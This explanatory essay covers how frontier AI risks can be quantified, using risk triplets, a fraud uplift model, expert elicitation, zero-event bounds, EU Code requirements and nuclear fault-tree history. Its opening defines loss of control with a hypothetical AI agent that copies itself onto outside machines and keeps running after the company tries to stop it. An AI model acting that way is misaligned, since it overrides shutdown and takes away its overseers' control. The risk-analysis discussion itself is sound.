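# Which frontier AI risks can be quantified and which cannot

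## What it means to quantify a risk from AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments, researchers and the companies that build these models worry that they could contribute to serious harms such as increased fraud, attacks on power grids, biological weapons, or systems that nobody can switch off. People usually describe these risks with words like "significant" or "low". To quantify a risk is to state the probability or frequency of a defined harm as a number, along with how uncertain that number is. For example, "AI will make online fraud much worse" could be quantified as "there is a 90% chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost the country's banks between $200 million and $2 billion next year". An estimate like this quantifies the risk even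 if it turns out to be wrong.

How hard an AI risk is to quantify depends on the harm. Banks and police forces record thousands of frauds, so anyone estimating next year's losses can start from those records. There is no recorded case of humanity losing control of its AI systems, and specialists disagree about how it would happen.

It helps to separate three kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write ten thousand convincing messages in the style of a bank. Loss of control is when AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent that runs a company's servers might copy itself onto outside machines and keep working there after the company tries to stop it, with nobody able to find all the copies. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes institutions,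 incentives or the balance of power, with no single attack or accident behind it. For example, if law firms stopped hiring trainees because AI did the trainees' work, there might be few lawyers left in fifteen years who could spot the AI's mistakes.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The definition of risk that most of this work uses comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks "what is the risk?" is really asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

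R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"The risk from AI" therefore has no likelihood until someone specifies which scenario they mean and which damage they are measuring.

Many textbooks start with a simpler definition. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, for example, multiplies a scenario's probability per year by its damage to get an expected loss in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, because multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent, minor harm. An event that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people and an event that kills one person every year both come to one expected death a year, but no government would prepare for them in the same way. They therefore described risk as probability *and* consequence, and drew it as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

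The objection to multiplying probability by severity applies especially to frontier AI, where the most feared scenarios would cause enormous harm and are perhaps very unlikely. Multiplication is still useful within one narrow scenario whose harms are all of roughly similar size. It becomes misleading when someone adds the products for fraud and pandemics and reports the sum as a single figure.

The list of possible accidents may also be incomplete. Critics of an early reactor safety study worried about accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analysts should add a category called "other" and give it a probability as they would any other category, using the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. This at least makes the gap visible. But for a technology only a few years old, a clean record is weak evidence, and the "other" category may matter most.

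### The basic product and a small example

To get from the general definition to something one can calculate, analysts break a scenario into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, use four factors, which in their simplest form are:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

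Suppose 200 criminal groups in some country try to trick companies into paying false invoices, and each group makes five attempts a year. An attempt succeeds if an employee believes the message (10% of attempts), the criminals get from that employee's account into the payment system (50% of the times they reach this step), and the bank lets the transfer through (40% of the times they reach this step). Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $50,000. A new AI model then lets the groups write better messages faster. The share of employees who believe them rises to 15%, which raises the chance of success to 3%, and each group now has time for ten attempts a year.

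| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $3 million |

The $1 million is the baseline risk, the risk if attackers have no help from the AI in question. The extra $2 million is the uplift, the risk that the AI adds to the baseline. The chain of steps, with a value for each, is a risk model. Even this toy version shows where a defence would reduce losses. A bank that halved the share of false transfers it lets through would halve the losses in either column, however good the messages became.

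The product suits misuse best, because misuse involves people who make attempts. For loss of control, one can try to substitute AI systems for the criminal groups, but then one has to decide what counts as an "attempt" and estimate how often attempts would succeed, with no past catastrophe to check against. For structural risk, it is hard to say what an attempt would be. Murray and colleagues intend their method for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

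### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The 2% in the example could be either a frequency or a degree of belief. It would be a frequency if investigators had logged 1,000 attempts and found 20 successful thefts, and anyone could check it by counting again. It would be a degree of belief if there were no log and a fraud specialist had judged that about one attempt in fifty works.

Statisticians have argued for about two centuries over which of these should be called "probability". Kaplan and Garrick thought both sides were right but were talking about different things. They also explained how a belief can have a definite size. If you are about to draw one coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is how confident you are of drawing number 632 or lower. If you give your horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow, the listener knows exactly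 how sure you are, even though the race will happen only once.

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, set out three ways to express a likelihood. If a situation repeats, one can give a frequency. For a one-off, such as a mission to Mars, one can give only a degree of confidence. The third way, which Kaplan thought the most useful, combines the two into a probability *of* a frequency. It applies when a rate exists, at least in principle, but nobody knows it exactly. For example, a fraud analyst might be 90% confident that no more than 4% of attempts succeed. The 4% is a claim about how often fraud attempts succeed, and the 90% describes how good the analyst's evidence is.

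Two AI risks can be assigned the same probability even when only one of the estimates can be tested against records. If the chance that a false invoice gets paid is put at 2%, a year of records could show that figure to be wrong. There are no repeated trials to support a 2% estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of its AI systems.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that probability is meant for situations where data is scarce, in reply to people who would not use it there at all. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they added that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number, so a degree of belief need not depend on temperament. Their claim is about ideal reasoners, but specialists on AI seldom have the same evidence (much of it sits inside companies), and they disagree about what it implies even when they do. Probabilities can still describe sparse evidence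 accurately if they are spread over a wide enough range. Kaplan gave the example of a toxicity test in which a hundred mice take a low dose and none falls ill. The experimenter can rule out a high rate of illness but cannot tell a very low rate from one many times lower.

### Where the numbers come from

The most direct source is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or per opportunity. If 500 hospitals suffered 40 ransomware attacks over four years, the base rate was 0.02 attacks per hospital per year. The set of past cases used to calculate the rate is called the reference class, and much of the disagreement over base rates is about which cases to include. A large city hospital may have little in common with the other 499, and attack rates from before criminals had capable AI may be a poor guide to later rates.

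When records are lacking, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical judgements from specialists. In the version that Murray and colleagues follow, a variant of the older Delphi method, specialists first make private estimates, then discuss each other's reasoning, and then revise. This procedure is meant to stop the most senior or most talkative person from setting the answer, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the participants has. Because few people know both AI and a field such as the economics of cybercrime, Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models as extra estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

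Specialists usually give a range as well as a best guess. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimator is well calibrated, the true value will fall outside about one in ten of these intervals. If it falls outside far more often, the intervals are too narrow.

Analysts can combine several ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. In the baseline column of the invoice example, suppose the analyst's 90% interval for each of the four factors runs from a third of the stated value to three times that value.[^1] If the four errors are independent, 90% of the results fall between about $110,000 and $9 million. The median result is still $1 million, but the average is about $2.4 million because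 a few very large results raise it.

Suppose instead that a single mistake, such as an expert's general pessimism about crime, pushes all four factors in the same direction. The interval then stretches from about $12,000 to $81 million. Its width depends heavily on whether the errors move together, which a person has to judge because the computer cannot. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also largely from SaferAI, observes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

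[^1]: The figures assume a lognormal distribution for each factor, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios.

### What companies measure instead

AI companies have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release and what safeguards it needs. Most companies with published safety frameworks make these decisions without estimating expected harm. According to Murray and colleagues, writing in late 2025, a company using such a framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, assigns safeguards to each threshold, and tests which thresholds the model has reached.

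A capability is different from a risk. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. In the invoice example, a good test might establish that the AI's messages fool 15% of employees, where the criminals' own messages fooled 10%. That result is useful, but it covers only one of the three steps in one of the four factors. With the same score, losses would be very different in a country with twenty criminal groups, or in one whose banks checked every transfer.

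The companies' practice has reasonable arguments behind it. They can measure a capability in the laboratory before release, while it is much harder to find out how many people would misuse it and how hard they would try. A cautious threshold can also protect people without anyone knowing the exact risk. But the practice doesn't show how much harm remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether that amount is tolerable. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator limits failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and an engineer can compare a design with that figure. A numerical forecast is also easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significantly" more damage, which could fit almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change,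 its makers know that they have something to fix.

### What the EU's Code requires

Quantifying AI risk has legal weight in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones on the market, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code requires companies that sign to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how the harm could come about, and then estimate its probability and severity using at least state-of-the-art methods. Companies must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other risks. The Code's examples include concentration of power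 and threats to economic security, which are closer to structural risk.

The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The Code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the Code without quantifying anything in the sense used here. That may become harder over time because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods, and a one-word score for cyberattacks will be harder to defend once other companies routinely publish ranges. For now, one company could use "unlikely" to mean one in ten while another uses it to mean one in ten thousand.

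The Code's approach to deciding whether a risk is acceptable is close to what companies already do. For each of the four listed risks, signatories must set measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. Signatories must also leave a safety margin to account for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and must estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. They may give this estimate as a probability distribution, so the Code explicitly invites numerical forecasts of when a capability will arrive, while leaving numerical estimates of harm optional.

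Biology already shows the effects of this latitude. Companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The EU's AI Office can now press companies for more information. It gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

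## Conditions for a defensible estimate

A risk estimate is defensible if someone who doubts it can see where it came from and what would show it to be wrong. To meet that standard in full, an estimate needs seven things: a defined outcome, a relevant reference class with a known number of opportunities, countable initiating events, separately testable steps, known dependence between those steps, a process that stays stable over the forecast period, and feedback that can prove the estimate wrong. An estimate that lacks one of these may still be useful, but each missing condition tends to cause a particular kind of error.

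### Outcomes, reference classes and initiators

An outcome is well defined if two people who watched the same events would agree on whether it had happened. "A catastrophic AI incident next year" fails this test. One forecaster may have ten deaths in mind and another ten million, so if they answer 20% and 0.01%, nobody can tell whether they disagree.

Estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, often refer to different outcomes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some were about extinction, some about the collapse of civilisation, and some about an event such as a nuclear war, without stating how bad it would be. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*,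 splitting such a probability into the chance that the event happens and the chance that it then does enough damage to count. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of starting in some year and a 10% chance of ending civilisation once it starts, the probability of a war that year is 1% and the probability of a war that ends civilisation is 0.1%. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) added that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement, so someone has to decide what counts as one before anyone can estimate its probability.

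Specifying an outcome precisely can also change what experts are willing to say. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim then asked what fundamental reason made it impossible and what properties such a disease would need. Only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. The others reached a fair degree of agreement.

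To estimate a base rate for an outcome, an analyst has to choose a reference class, the set of cases in which to count it. Every event belongs to many classes with different rates, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. An insurer estimating the probability that hackers will black out a particular city next year could look at all cyberattacks on electricity companies, only those by state hackers, or blackouts from any cause. A narrower class contains fewer but more relevant cases, and no calculation determines how narrow it should be. For an event without precedent, the choice of class can determine the estimate. People kept control of nearly all earlier inventions, so an analyst who compares advanced AI with them might estimate a low risk of losing control. The estimate might be much higher if the analyst compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species, since humans have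 driven many animal species to extinction.

Analysts who agree on a model can still produce vastly different estimates. Two groups estimated the chance that laboratory research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic, and both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail to contain it. According to Beard and colleagues, the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because the groups interpreted the same historical record differently.

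A reference class also needs a count of how many times the event could have happened. If AI agents wrongly deleted customers' files twelve times last year, the rate is one in a hundred if they did 1,200 jobs and one in a million if they did 12 million. Incident databases usually record the incidents but not the number of jobs.

Initiators are the people or AI systems that start each event, such as the 200 criminal groups in the invoice example. The expected loss is proportional to their number, so if there might be 20 groups or 2,000, the expected loss might be $100,000 or $10 million. AI companies are badly placed to count initiators. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) suggests that governments survey malicious groups and share their findings with the companies. When the initiators are AI systems, it is hard to know what to count as one initiator. A company may run a million copies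 of one model, but if they all have the same flaw, they are closer to one initiator than to a million.

### Steps and the links between them

An event that has never happened may consist of steps that have. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the probability that a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962 would lead to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Safety engineers do something similar with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. This lets each value have its own evidence, but the advantage is lost if one of the values is a guess. In the invoice example, suppose investigators have carefully measured everything except how often the bank lets a false transfer through, which could be anything from 0.1% to 40%. The expected loss could then be anything from $2,500 to $1 million.

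Splitting a question into steps can also change the answer when the values come from a panel of experts. Beard and colleagues point out that the panel's median for each step, multiplied together, may be far from its median for the whole. Suppose three experts judge how likely it is that someone builds a superintelligent AI, and how likely it is that the AI would then cause human extinction:

| | AI is built | Extinction, if built | Both |
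|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Expert B | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expert C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, while the median of the experts' overall answers is 0.9%. Real experts would disagree less neatly than these invented ones, but readers of a survey report that gives only the medians could not see the problem.

Analysts who measure the probability of each step well will still get the wrong product if they ignore how the steps depend on each other. Suppose a company has three checks on payments, and tests find that each check lets through about 10% of fraudsters. If the checks fail independently, about one fraudster in a thousand gets past all three. But suppose one fraudster in ten is an expert who beats each check 90% of the time, while the others beat each check 1% of the time. Each check still lets through about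 10%, but about 7% of all fraudsters now get past all three, some seventy times as many. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, so the company would have to test the second check on people who had already beaten the first.

Fault trees handle such links poorly. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how likely each event is given the events that lead to it. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and where evidence is sparse the result often depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. Repeated attempts can also be linked, since attackers learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues warn that a model that treats each phishing attempt as an independent, identical trial will underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

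### Stability and feedback

A past rate helps predict future rates only if the process behind it stays much the same. Laboratory safety standards have generally risen, so old accident records may overstate the present danger of a leak. Air travel, very large cities and factory farms may have made natural pandemics more likely than the historical record implies. Analysts can identify such trends more easily than they can estimate how much each one has changed the rate.

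The risk from an AI model can change even when the model does not. Caputo and colleagues mention that this can happen when a skilled new malicious group appears, someone discovers a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), or better software tools let an old model do more. A careful estimate made at a model's release could therefore be out of date within months.

Forecasts over short periods are easier to defend. The Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Beard and colleagues note that the superforecasters' advantage shrank markedly for questions more than twelve months ahead. It is unclear whether this limit is specific to those forecasters or applies to long-range prediction in general.

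Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets hundreds of such results a year. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe) concludes that experts commonly give invalid probabilities in fields with low "learnability", where they lack relevant data or feedback on outcomes.

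One remedy is the statistician Roger Cooke's method, which asks experts questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. Beard and colleagues doubt that it can work for existential risks, because there are no past cases to ask about. An expert who correctly predicts next year's AI milestones may deserve more trust about the following decades, but there is no obvious way to work out how much more. Prediction markets have the same difficulty. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on human extinction, but it cannot reward anyone for predicting extinction correctly, so it asks people to forecast in good faith.

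An estimate of catastrophic risk can be corrected if it has consequences that people can observe before the catastrophe. If a model of attacks on power grids implies fifty serious break-ins for every blackout, a few years of break-in records could show that the model is wrong before any blackout occurs.

### What a quiet record rules out

The most severe catastrophes have never happened, so, as GCRI observes, nobody can quantify them from past events. But their absence so far sets an upper bound on their rate.

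Suppose that events occur at random at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The probability of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a quiet record, one sets this probability to 5% and solves for *r*:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n years, the 95% upper limit on its annual rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events would have been less than 5%. Fifty years without an event therefore rule out only rates above about 6% a year, and getting the limit down to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without one. The same rule works for trials, so the hundred healthy mice in Kaplan's example put the upper limit at about 3% per mouse.

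A dangerous process can easily produce a record with no disasters in it. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid impact with a true probability of 0.4% a year. A century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no impact, and someone who took such a record at face value would underestimate the risk.

Pooling similar cases gives a longer record, which lowers the limit for each case but not for the whole group. If 200 power grids have each gone fifty years without a certain kind of collapse, that is 10,000 grid-years, and the limit falls to 0.03% per grid per year. This is useful to the operator of one grid, provided the grids are alike and do not share a weakness that could bring them all down together. It does not help someone estimate the chance of a collapse somewhere in the world, because with 200 grids at 0.03% each, the limit for the world is again 6% a year.

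All of this assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for a technology that changes every few months. If the rate has doubled every year, fifty years without an event provide only about as much evidence as two years at the present rate, because nearly all of the chances for an event fell in the last few years. The upper limit on the present rate is then about 1.5 events a year, which rules out almost nothing. Even with a constant rate, five years without an event would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 events a year, or a 45% chance of at least one event in a given year.

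The upper limit is also not a best guess, which requires an assumption about which probabilities were plausible before the record began. If every annual probability from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, then after *n* years without the event, the probability for the next year is 1/(n + 2), or about 1.9% after fifty years. Someone who initially thought the event almost impossible would estimate a much lower probability from the same record.

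Near misses can add information. If astronomers had seen several large asteroids pass close to the Earth during a century without impacts, they could estimate the impact rate much better than from the absence of impacts alone. Beard and colleagues also describe a bias that longer observation cannot remove. Nobody survives to record an event that kills every observer, so any record people can read would contain no such events, even if they were common.

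### Whether to give a number anyway

Specialists disagree about whether an analyst should still give a probability when most of these conditions fail. One side holds that any well-defined proposition can be given a probability, because a probability can express a degree of belief. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, associate this position with statisticians such as Dennis Lindley and summarize it as "probability is perfect". On this view, when experts give poor probabilities, the fault lies in how analysts question them. Training experts could improve their estimates somewhat. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, but few who publish estimates of existential risk report having had any.

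This side also argues that withholding a number only hides the judgement. Suppose a government declines to spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $1 billion disaster. If it is weighing only expected costs, it has acted as if the disaster had less than a 1% chance per year, even if no official wrote that down. A written figure would give critics something to dispute. Beard and colleagues suspect that researchers often leave out their uncertainty and reasoning to protect their reputations, since admitting doubt looks weak and a clear argument is easier to attack.

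Opponents argue that a single number misleads under deep uncertainty. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from Knight's work and argues that frontier AI is harder still, because nobody can even list all the relevant events. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors know to look for liver damage, laboratory tests can detect it, and researchers can count the cases. The paper's objection is serious, because nobody can hold a degree of belief about an event that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category leaves room for such events, but analysts have little evidence for how much probability to assign it.

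Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a score can make a highly uncertain estimate look precise, a particular concern when officials use it to compare unrelated risks or divide a budget. They also note that a single frontier AI risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, which one figure cannot represent well.

The same probability can rest on very different knowledge. Flage and colleagues compare an ordinary coin with an unknown process that produces either a 1 or a 0. Most people would give heads a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about the other process, and considers every possible rate equally likely, would also give a 1 a 50% chance. After seeing a single 1, that person would raise the chance of another 1 to 67%, while one head would hardly change anyone's estimate for the coin. The full distribution over possible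 rates can capture this difference, but it has to reach the person making the decision, who often sees only the 50%.

Flage and colleagues therefore reject "probability is perfect" as a general rule. They accept it where the person who judges the probability also makes the decision. In public policy, experts usually do the first and politicians the second, and the politicians cannot see what the experts knew or assumed. Giving a range instead of a single figure is an obvious remedy, but an analyst who finds 30% arbitrary may find "between 20% and 50%" arbitrary twice over. Their practical advice for cases of poor knowledge is to keep the exact probability and report the strength of the knowledge behind it. Knowledge is weak if any one of these is true:

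- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data is missing or unreliable
- experts disagree
- people do not understand the phenomenon well, or have no models that predict it well

The knowledge behind an estimate is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and well-understood models predict accurately enough. A 2% estimate for invoice fraud could rest on strong knowledge, while the knowledge behind the same estimate for loss of control would be weak on all four conditions.

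*Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (Aven, 2019) turns this into a standard for decisions, under which food counts as safe if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough. A tiny probability that depends on a doubtful assumption would not meet this standard.

The label does not help a minister decide what to do with "2%, weak knowledge", because the true risk could be much higher or much lower. Flage and colleagues suggest finding the assumptions that matter most by changing them one at a time. For example, if a safety study of a chemical plant assumes that leaking gas ignites at once, the analysts should recalculate the deaths for a delay of thirty seconds. The minister can then ask about the assumptions that greatly change the result and ignore those that barely affect it. Baum's reply points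 out that only some decisions need a probability, and a cheap safeguard may be worth having whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

Specialists still disagree about how to characterise risk, and *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects for risk characterization* (Thekdi and Aven, 2025) describes several divergent approaches. But reporting likelihood and knowledge separately is workable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses one set of terms for how likely a finding is and another for how confident its authors are in it.

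### The Oxford convening's rule

In June 2025, experts from government, industry, academia and civil society proposed a working rule for when to quantify AI risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had convened them to discuss risk tiers, which are bands of expected harm, each with required safeguards. Caputo and colleagues report that the rule calls for quantitative estimates where modelling is possible. Where the error bars would be unacceptably large, risk managers should work systematically through scenarios and state the level of risk clearly in words.

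Cyberattacks were their main candidate for quantification, for three reasons. Cybersecurity is a mature field, so there is a baseline for measuring what AI adds. Organisations already report incidents, so many attacks will become known. And minor harms should appear before major ones, because AI will be able to exploit weak systems before it can break into well-defended ones. The third reason is the weakest, because it assumes that capabilities improve gradually and that attackers use them as they arrive. A group that saved its best methods for one large attack would cause no minor harms beforehand to serve as a warning.

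Ziosi and colleagues class loss of control as hard to quantify. Its possible outcomes vary so much that its severity is hard to estimate, and the lack of relevant historical data makes its likelihood hard to estimate too. The Oxford memo treats this as a gap that research might close, but it describes damage to the information environment and to fundamental rights as seeming "inherently qualitative". Researchers can count false news stories, but there is no obvious unit for measuring the harm to a society whose citizens no longer know what to believe.

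For risks assessed qualitatively, the memo proposes choosing a set of representative scenarios. The top tier would correspond to a scenario happening in full, and lower tiers to parts of it happening. If that is impossible, companies would fall back on tiers of model capability, which is roughly what they use now. Every tier would include a safety buffer so that a borderline model is not placed too low. The buffer would be larger where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is severe.

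The memo sets no maximum acceptable error bar and leaves the criteria for choosing between numbers and scenarios to later work. The seven conditions could supply some of those criteria, but they apply to specific cases, whereas the memo mostly sorts risks by subject, using numbers for cyber and scenarios for loss of control. Ransomware against hospitals meets most of the conditions. A cyberattack that blacks out half a continent has no comparable record, and very few actors could plausibly launch one, so it may belong with the scenarios even though it is a cyber risk.

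## How other fields estimate events that have never happened

Engineers can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened if they know which failures would cause it and how often each one occurs. This is a mechanism-based estimate. In the early 1970s, US engineers estimated this way how often a nuclear reactor would overheat and damage its core, although no commercial reactor of the standard American type had yet done so. Physicists have used theory and astronomy to argue that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth.

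### A reactor fault tree

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. The main cooling pumps run on electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators at the plant should start. If they fail too, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can cool the core for some hours.

Analysts lay out the possible outcomes in an event tree. It starts from an initiating event, here the loss of the grid, and splits at each safety system into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails. To find how likely a system is to fail, they draw a fault tree that traces the failure down to faults in single components. The tree connects these faults through "or" gates, where any one of several faults is enough, and "and" gates, where all of them must happen.

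Here is the calculation for a plant with two generators, using invented failure rates:

- A generator fails if it does not start (0.5% of the time) *or* if it starts but stops too early (1.5%). It avoids both faults 99.5% × 98.5% ≈ 98% of the time, so it fails about 2% of the time.
- The generators leave the plant without power only if the first *and* the second fail. If their failures are independent, the chance is 2% × 2% = 0.04%.
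- The steam-driven pump then fails 10% of the time, which brings the chance down to 0.004%.
- The grid fails once in twenty years, so this sequence damages the core 0.05 × 0.00004 = 0.000002 times a year, or once in 500,000 years.

A real plant has many such sequences, and analysts add up their frequencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an example total of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one damaged core in about 26,000 years of running one reactor.

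The rates for components come from tests and ordinary operation. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles 15 years of records from US plants on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, how often they are out of service for maintenance, and how often initiating events occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these figures in its own risk models.

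### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying 2% by 2% is the doubtful step in the example. General Electric did the same kind of multiplication in 1966, according to Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). The company assumed that each of three major subsystems in one of its reactors would fail only once in a hundred years, and so put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. Multiplying is correct only if nothing can disable two subsystems together. In the example, one batch of bad fuel could stop both generators, and a technician who adjusts one of them wrongly may make the same mistake on the other. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The fraudster who beats all three of a company's payment checks poses the same problem.

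Plant records can be used to correct for failures with a shared cause. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) counted cases between 2006 and 2020 in which emergency generators started but did not keep running. They found about 182 independent failures and three common-cause events. For a plant with two generators, they estimate that 1.4% of failure events disable both. In the example, at least one generator fails in about 4% of grid failures, so a shared cause disables both in roughly 0.05% (1.4% of 4%).[^2] Adding this to the 0.04% from independent failures more than doubles the chance of losing both generators, to about 0.09%.

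The correction matters more as plants add backups. If failures were independent, a third generator would make a total loss of power fifty times less likely. Under Ma and Kvarfordt's estimate that 0.35% of failure events in a group of three disable all three, a third generator makes it only about four times less likely. These shares are uncertain because they are based on few events. The 90% interval for the 1.4% share runs from 0.2% to 3.3%, so the chance of losing both generators in the example could be from 0.05% to 0.16%.

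Some shared causes of failure do not appear in the records. In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear complex at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 would have been about one in a hundred billion. Years of tests on dry ground would not have corrected that figure, because they would not have shown that a flood could disable the generators together.

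[^2]: This assumes that failures to start share a cause as often as failures to keep running.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators had long judged reactor safety without probabilities. They relied on cautious design, a set of assumed accidents that a plant had to withstand, and several layers of protection (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). In 1975, a team under Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first comprehensive attempt to quantify the risk. Its results implied about one core-damage accident every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a 2016 review from the NRC's research office by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues.

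The NRC presented the study to the public as strong reassurance. Its press release put the risk of fatal injury in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year for a person living near a reactor. It also described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that their error ranges were "greatly understated". It cited data that was often inadequate, the inability of Rasmussen's team to quantify common-cause failures, and some questionable statistical methods. The group also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse,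 and that the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft.

The NRC accepted these findings in its *Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*, issued in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data was good enough, and it supported wider use of the method. The Lewis group had called fault and event trees the best available tool when there is adequate data. *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from the MacNeil/Lehrer Report, reported that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study. In a reply to a letter of 23 January, the NRC denied having withdrawn its support.

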